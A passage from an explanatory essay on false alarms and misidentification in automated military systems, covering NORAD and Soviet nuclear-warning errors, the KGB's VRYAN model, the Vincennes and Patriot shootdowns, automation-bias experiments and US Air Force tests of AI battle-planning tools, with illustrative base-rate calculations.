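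One of the four alarms began with real missiles, which the Soviet Union fired from submarines near the Kuril Islands during a training exercise in March 1980. The sensors detected the launch correctly, but the computers' range of possible impact points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

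### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The attack was a simulation that had got into the live warning system.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a report that a White House aide, William Odom, forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. NORAD's own staff saw contradictions at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches, though both systems were working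 normally. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference settled the matter in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him. Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's report came much sooner after the event, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

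Brown's report does not mention the telephone call at three in the morning that features in a well-known story about the alarm. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from waking the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats the story, but researchers have since questioned it.

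According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was part of a test of NORAD's computers, and nobody could fully explain how it crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. Even without such an error, the underlying mistake was human, because people had arranged for test software and live warnings to share a system.

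Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and how a switch in the wrong position caused an Australian ground station to send out test data as real on 6 March. In both cases a general at NORAD was watching the test, so the staff recognised the error and no forces reacted. The air force later paid $16 million for a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress.

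After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the reply was insulting. He also told colleagues that such false alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

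### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers to start the engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed missiles coming from Soviet territory, and later the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines. The episode lasted about half an hour, according to the timings in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a Pentagon briefing paper that also records a sudden count of 200 missiles.

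Hart and Goldwater list three things that convinced the command posts within minutes that the data were false: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the call also triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

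The fault was in the equipment that sent messages out, not in the computers that analysed the sensor data. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip had begun randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see this because they had no display of outgoing messages.

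NORAD ran the system in the same configuration again to find the fault. The error recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) noted that this time the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

The false alarm resulted from both the chip's failure and a human decision to use a real warning as a test message. NORAD changed the format, added checks on outgoing messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. These were sensible repairs to known faults, but the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported to Congress that false events had not stopped.

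Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step and many more steps were required between starting an engine and attacking. They were less comfortable about the confusion that followed, because a crew busy tracing stray data might be slow to recognise a real attack, and an enemy could send stray data first to cause that delay.

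The political scientist Scott Sagan, as the National Security Archive recounts, argues that officers might have launched the bombers if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. He also argues that blaming a cheap chip let the Pentagon avoid asking why its command system was so easy to confuse. Reporters at the time raised the danger that Soviet warning officers might detect the American alert and respond with one of their own, which a Pentagon official would not rule out.

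### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet alarm came from a sensor. Most accounts of it rely on interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, gave years later. Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had been Petrov's superior, also described it publicly in the 1990s. The details are therefore less certain than those of the American cases, for which there are reports from the same week.

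Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a new network of launch-detection satellites called Oko, or "eye". The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported four more launches.

*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated that Soviet satellites gave Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, while the older radars gave about 13. Radar could therefore neither confirm nor rule out an attack until about 17 minutes after the satellites first reported it. Once an attack was confirmed, Soviet leaders would in most circumstances have had no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and give orders.

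Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, an argument about human behaviour that was not in the software. He also said that he distrusted the new system and that other operators had told him they saw no missiles, but he admitted that he wasn't sure. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software had misclassified as the flames of rocket motors.

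His reasoning was good but not foolproof, because a state that wanted to destroy an enemy's leaders before they could react might well start with a few missiles. How close the alarm came to causing a war is disputed. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone.

### Why most alarms are false

Petrov and the American officers were right to be sceptical, and a short calculation shows why. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, that the satellites would detect 99% of attacks, and that they raise one false alarm a year. A million days is about 2,740 years, so in that time there would be one attack and about 2,740 false alarms. The probability that a particular alarm is real is

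(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 1/365) ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The 99% detection rate hardly matters here because the base rate of real attacks is so low that even one false alarm a year outnumbers them by thousands to one.

A radar could then check each alarm. If it also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, about 2.7 of the 2,740 false alarms would pass this second check, along with roughly one real attack. A confirmed alarm would be some 700 times more likely to be real than an alarm from the first sensor alone, but the probability would still be only about 26%.

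The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If 1% of the false alarms came from a cause that affects both, such as test data in a shared computer, about 30 would get through instead of 2.7, and the probability would fall to 3%. If every error were shared, the second sensor would add no information. Treating shared errors as independent is the double counting that misled the navy in the strait. Shared errors also made the direct lines so important in 1979 and 1980, because the false data entered at NORAD, after the sensors, and another display fed by NORAD would have shown the same data.

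The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The table compares an ordinary day with a severe crisis in which the daily chance of attack is one in 1,000, a figure again chosen only for illustration.

| Evidence for the attack | Alarm is real: ordinary day | Alarm is real: severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 26% | 99.7% |
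| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 3% | 97% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 0.04% | 26% |

A satellite signal of a missile launch that would almost certainly be false on an ordinary day is quite possibly real in a crisis. Leaders judge how likely an attack was before the signal arrived from their view of the other side's intentions, which a launch detector can't measure. If they have greatly overestimated the danger, they will be too quick to believe a false alarm. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union was using a computer to help assess the other side's intentions.

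### The VRYAN model

Strategists distinguish tactical warning, that missiles are already in flight, from strategic warning, that an enemy may be preparing to launch them. NORAD's computers and Oko gave tactical warning, while VRYAN, a computer model at the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave strategic warning. Its name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

The main public description of VRYAN is in a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the work of US intelligence agencies. The US government declassified most of the study in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but much of what it knew about VRYAN came from a few sources, whose names the government still withholds.

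The KGB developed the model in the 1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The model had a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The board did not have the list of elements but reported that they were the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

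VRYAN produced a single score for the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power, with the United States set at 100. The KGB's experts considered 60 safe and 70 a comfortable margin, while a score below 40 meant the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The thresholds depended on an assumption that the United States might attack by surprise if it ever became decisively stronger. The analysts therefore treated a decline in relative Soviet power as a rise in the danger of war. The computer could show that the Soviet economy was falling behind, but it did not test whether this made an American first strike more likely. Its designers had made that judgement in advance. It is also not obvious that anyone could learn from the Second World War how much a currency reserve or a steelworks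 should count in a nuclear war.

If VRYAN's figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. It is uncertain what would have happened next. The study contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks, but censors removed the words that introduce it, so readers cannot tell who made the claim or how firmly. The board found no evidence that VRYAN was connected to any military plan, and it could not determine how much the Politburo relied on the model.

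It did give reasons why the leaders might have taken the number seriously. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and Soviet military doctrine held that the side that launched a large missile strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. Their forces were also vulnerable. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

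### Looking for signs of an attack

The KGB also sent people to look for evidence of a planned nuclear strike. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, its chairman and later the country's leader, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for such a strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from the KGB archives in Ukraine. Also in 1981, the KGB began requiring its stations worldwide to report on possible American preparations for a first strike. The station in the United States received so many requests that it set up a large VRYAN unit.

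Orders like these can increase the fear they are supposed to test. Suppose there are 100 warning signs, such as lights on late in a defence ministry, and each has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week and a 10% chance if an attack is coming. These numbers are also illustrative, and the calculation assumes the signs are independent. In an ordinary week, an officer will see about five signs. Each is twice as likely if an attack is coming, so an analyst who counts only those five doubles the odds of attack five times, a 32-fold increase. An analyst who also counts the 95 signs that did not appear would instead reduce the odds to about a fifth of their original value. Officers ordered to report signs of war will naturally report the five and leave out the 95.

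Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described colleagues who did not believe the alarming signs they reported but sent them because Moscow had asked. Headquarters apparently took the resulting reports as grounds to ask for more.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that, according to the FBI, US agencies had also sometimes given double agents material about American weapons and strategy that the Soviet Union could have read as preparation for a first strike. Such a strike was conceivable in principle. The National Security Archive points out that the first US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included an option to strike first if Washington learned of an impending Soviet attack.

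The declassified pages do not show that the officers' reports went into the VRYAN computer. The model and the search for signs may have influenced the Politburo separately. But both were based on the same suspicion, so their agreement would have been weak evidence for it.

### How close the 1983 war scare came to war

By the autumn of 1983, US-Soviet relations were very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles had a range of 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet planners estimated it at 2,500 km and calculated that a first strike on the capital would leave about 8 minutes of warning.

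In early November NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It was mainly an exercise for headquarters, but some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet intelligence stations in the West received orders to report unusual military activity. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air force in Europe, recommended against raising the American alert level in response. He made a good decision without knowing the full extent of the Soviet alert, which became clear only two weeks after the exercise had ended.

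US intelligence at first saw the Soviet talk of war as largely propaganda. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, said that Moscow was exaggerating the danger and did not expect a military confrontation soon. An assessment for the president in May 1984 went further and stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Its main argument was that only selected air units had gone on alert, whereas a country expecting a nuclear attack would have prepared all its forces.

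The Advisory Board disagreed. It replied that a force-wide alert was a poor test because US intelligence had not seen one since the Second World War, and that a worried government might raise its readiness quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid and that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

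The board's criticism of the analysts' method has held up better than its dramatic phrase. The analysts had picked the explanation they thought most likely and dismissed the others. The board wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Taking a Soviet bluff seriously would do little harm, but if Washington dismissed a real Soviet fear, another realistic exercise might lead to war. Even a modest probability that the fear was real was therefore a reason to conduct exercises more carefully.

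Historians still disagree about whether the war scare was real. The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years getting the board's study released, considers it strong evidence of a real scare, and quotes critics who call such work "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Simon Miles, a historian who has worked in East European archives, argues that Soviet intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise and that the KGB's warning programme was still incomplete in 1983.

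Part of the disagreement is about two different claims. There is fairly strong evidence that some senior officials feared an American first strike in the early 1980s, including secret speeches that could not have served as propaganda. There is much weaker evidence that those officials came close to ordering an attack during Able Archer. The alert was limited, and nobody has produced a Soviet order or Politburo decision to prepare a strike. Still, more people might have believed Oko's false report of five missiles if it had come during the exercise instead of six weeks earlier.

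### AI in nuclear warning today

US commanders want AI to process information for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but not to decide on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decisions by sorting large amounts of data faster, but that it must never make the decisions. This was mostly a statement of intent, since by his account the command was still exploring the technology as it modernised its systems.

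Such a limit is worth having, and several governments have formally pledged human control. But it would have allowed every system described above, because NORAD's computers, Oko and VRYAN only gave people information. The officers who corrected them could do so because they had another source of information or saw a number on the screen that made no sense. A trained classifier might mistake sunlight for a missile launch less often than Oko did. But if the satellite and radar software were both trained on the same simulated attacks, they could share an error, like the sonar and radio classifiers in the strait.

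In 2021 NORAD and US Northern Command ran trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. That July, General Glen VanHerck, who led both commands, told reporters that the software combined data from existing sensors and looked for changes in an adversary's routine, such as an unusual number of cars in a car park or a submarine preparing to leave port. It then alerted staff, who could point another satellite at the place. He said this could give leaders days of notice instead of hours or minutes, and that people would still make all the decisions.

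Software can demonstrably flag a change in a pattern and prompt someone to look more closely. This single-purpose task is useful, but predicting what the adversary will do next is a larger claim, and VanHerck gave no figures for how often the alerts were wrong. A full car park might mean a mobilisation or a football match. A second satellite can confirm that the cars are there but not why, so strategic warning has no real equivalent of the two-sensor rule.

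Private companies sell forecasts as well. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Rhombus Power, a Californian firm, had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client four months in advance, with 80% certainty. US intelligence agencies were also warning of an invasion by late 2021. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the 80% figure was justified. If a company gave the same figure for ten borders and war broke out on one of them, it could advertise that success even though the other nine wars didn't happen. To judge the company's accuracy, a buyer would need to see all its forecasts, including those that were wrong.

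## Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003: air-defence systems that led crews to shoot at the wrong aircraft

The officers who recognised the missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 as false only had to advise their superiors. An air-defence crew may have to decide within a minute whether to fire, and cannot recall the missile after a mistake. Official inquiries have reconstructed two such mistakes in detail, one on a US Navy cruiser in 1988 and one at a US Army missile battery in 2003. The systems involved, Aegis and Patriot, were single-purpose and rule-based, like the warning computers.

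### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Aegis, a US Navy air-defence system, combines a long-range radar, computers that track each aircraft, and missiles. In 1988 it gave the crew each object's position, speed, altitude and identity signal, but it could not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew had to work out what each object was.

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The Iran-Iraq war had spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf, and US warships were escorting tankers. The crew had reason to expect an air attack. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit a US warship, the Stark, by mistake. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

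Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes almost second by second from the ship's data tapes.

Aegis detected the airliner just after take-off, 47 nautical miles away and heading for the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming out of Iran. The supervisor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, which listed Flight 655 as leaving at 9:50. He also had the aircraft's reply to the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can reply in the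 Mode III format, while Mode II is reserved for military aircraft. Flight 655 replied in Mode III, with the code 6760, for the whole flight.

At about 10:20 the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced it. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, and its symbol moved towards the ship, but for almost 90 seconds he left his set displaying replies from the area over Bandar Abbas. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from the airfield could have reached the ship. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

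The crew of the Vincennes told the regional naval commander that an F-14 was approaching and that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, provided they warned the aircraft first, but he had no time to check the identification. When one officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be an airliner, the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The warnings were unlikely to work. Five of the nine were sent on a military frequency, which airliners would not answer, according to the navy's briefing. They described the aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant. A month earlier, a British Airways pilot had obeyed a US warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

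Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. By then one of the ship's guns had jammed, and Vincennes had turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated the air picture began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet, and everyone on board died.

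| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Altitude 15 miles from the ship | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude around the time of firing | Above 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed around the time of firing | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

The tapes are strong evidence because the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both showed a steady climb. Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew had reported a descent. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack. He also thought the officer running the air-defence desk was weak, and took it on himself to keep the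 captain informed.

The investigators also considered a simpler mistake. As an aircraft approaches, its range falls even if it is climbing. The petty officer would have seemed to report a descent if he mixed up the two numbers on his display, or if he read out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. Later events may also have affected some of the testimony. One controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's true altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

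The display made the error harder to catch. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to read it as a number on a smaller console display. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser, who had the correct figure in front of him but passed on the petty officer's reports without checking them. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser testified, explaining that he had worked with these people and found them reliable. Rogers had moved him from the air-defence desk to a seat beside his own and given the desk to a less experienced officer, which removed a second check.

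The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

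All three judged that Rogers, who had under four minutes, had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon faulted the adviser for not verifying the information. The US Department of Defense papers mention only one administrative censure, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. The military was judging its own people, so its verdict on blame deserves some caution. Its account of the facts is more persuasive because much of it is embarrassing to the military, including the finding that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight.

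Another American warship, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. They had an easier task because the aircraft was not heading for them and they were not fighting gunboats.

In the month before the shooting, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf at the time, so crews seldom treated an airliner as suspicious enough to challenge. This is the nearest figure to a measure of how often Aegis crews identified aircraft correctly, which Fogarty's team did not calculate.

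### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

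The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the rules for classifying missiles were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and a descending jet also fit the rules.

The software treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile. The more often friendly transponders fail, the weaker that sign is. Suppose missiles never reply and friendly aircraft fail to reply 5% of the time (an illustrative figure). A missile is then 20 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. But if there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, roughly the ratio in this war, the odds that a target that doesn't reply is a missile are only 20 to 4,000, or about one in 200. The flight path would have to provide nearly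 all the remaining evidence, and the rules for judging it were loose.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

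The crew had completed their training and followed their rules of engagement. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its officials said the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because transponders do fail and an air-defence system has to allow for it. The British list of causes is more useful because it includes several that the army could fix before another transponder failed.

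On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot. The battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified an air-defence coordination centre, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The centre also designated the jet's path as a missile track. If it relied on the battery's data, this was another case of double counting. Operators also saw "spurious targets" that the system had identified as incoming ballistic missiles, according to a CBS report quoted in an article in the same database. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 detected a Patriot battery's radar, and its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and fired on it.

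The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of these interceptions were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

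The panel was much more critical of how Patriot dealt with friendly aircraft. Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The panel also found that the links between air-defence systems were too weak for them to share and match tracks as planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating mode was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack in which people could not keep up, but in this war there were nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

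Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But those two aircraft were nearly one in five of its eleven known targets; the other nine were missiles. The first rate is more relevant to a pilot, who wants to know the risk on one flight, while the second is closer to what a Patriot crew needs to know before firing. The rates differ so much because the base rate of enemy missiles was low, as with the false warnings of nuclear attack.

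Misidentification remains a danger, although it is not always clear which weapon was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a more recent friendly-fire case. Many observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, and the investigation was still under way.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

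On Vincennes the computer's data were largely right and people misread or ignored them, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which makes sense for a system that was too automatic. But on Vincennes people already made the important judgements, and Rogers would have done better to trust the altitude on the console than the man shouting over the intercom.

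More human checking therefore helps only if people can tell when the machine is wrong. Suppose that software identifies 95% of aircraft correctly. A crew that always follows it is also right 95% of the time. A second crew checks every result and catches half of the software's errors, but wrongly overrules it in 5% of the cases where it was right:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.93

The second crew is right about 93% of the time, slightly less often than the first. If it wrongly overruled the software in only 1% of those cases, it would be right about 97% of the time. These numbers are invented, and they give every error equal weight, although shooting down an airliner and missing a fighter are not equally serious.

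Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both this and automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Earlier research on automation bias had often covered only pilots or older kinds of automation. Horowitz and Kahn recruited members of the public partly to compare countries without the effects of specialist training.

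Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by visible features. They identified each aircraft, then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, with high or low confidence, and was either right or wrong. These eight combinations were supplemented by a ninth group of cases with no advice.

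The cases without advice show how well people do alone, and any drop in performance after wrong advice measures how far it misled them. Comparing the human analyst with the algorithm shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to any confident adviser. The second possibility matters because Rogers's adviser deferred to a colleague, with much the same result as if he had deferred to a faulty computer.

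People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator too trusting, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

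*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies the same method to people at the US Military Academy and compares them with the general public. Participants judge aircraft by wing taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They do five practice rounds with clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds in random order. The instructions tell them how much testing and training the adviser has had. Using academy participants brings the research closer to military users, although students are not serving officers deciding whether to fire a weapon.

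Both experiments also leave out much of what went wrong on Vincennes and in Kuwait. The participants were not under attack, their mistakes killed no one, and they had not spent weeks hearing that an attack was likely. Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong, so half the advice was wrong if each kind came up equally often. A Patriot system is right nearly all the time, and an operator may never see it make a serious error. People probably check such a system less carefully than one that has just misled them, so the experiments could underestimate automation bias in the field.

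## The US Air Force's tests of machine-made battle plans, 2025 and 2026

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had to judge one object at a time, whereas people using software that writes battle plans may have to judge hundreds of proposals for a single problem. The US Air Force has tested such software since April 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The results are among the few public figures on how quickly machines plan and how often their plans would work. Almost all of these results come from the air force's own press releases and interviews.

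A DASH round lasts two weeks. In the early rounds, programmers watched battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, solve problems without help. The programmers then wrote a tool and improved it while the battle managers tried it in simulations. The air force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each round covered a small part of this work, so each tool has a single purpose. Some tools probably contain language models, since air force officials have discussed the risk that such models would invent facts, but outsiders cannot check because the air force has not named the companies involved.

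In DASH 1, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools also helped them find three times as many valid solutions, and that machine errors were "on par with human error". Because the staff used the tools second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

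DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for each target. Six companies and one air force team took part. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The size of the speed gain is unclear, because two officers gave figures that can't describe the same measurement. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the experiments, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster.

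### The comparison in DASH 3

In September 2025, DASH 3 required complete courses of action, which include supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing as well as weapons. Seven teams supplied tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike, to unusual ones, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

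Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the air force's own account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same description.

These figures compare the best of seven tools with what appears to be typical human performance. The best of any group will look better than the average, partly through luck. If each tool had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and the judges graded 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 95%. Luck would matter much less with hundreds of plans per tool. But luck can't explain the whole gap. If the tools had been no better than the people, at 48%, the best of seven would have averaged only about 63% with 20 plans each.

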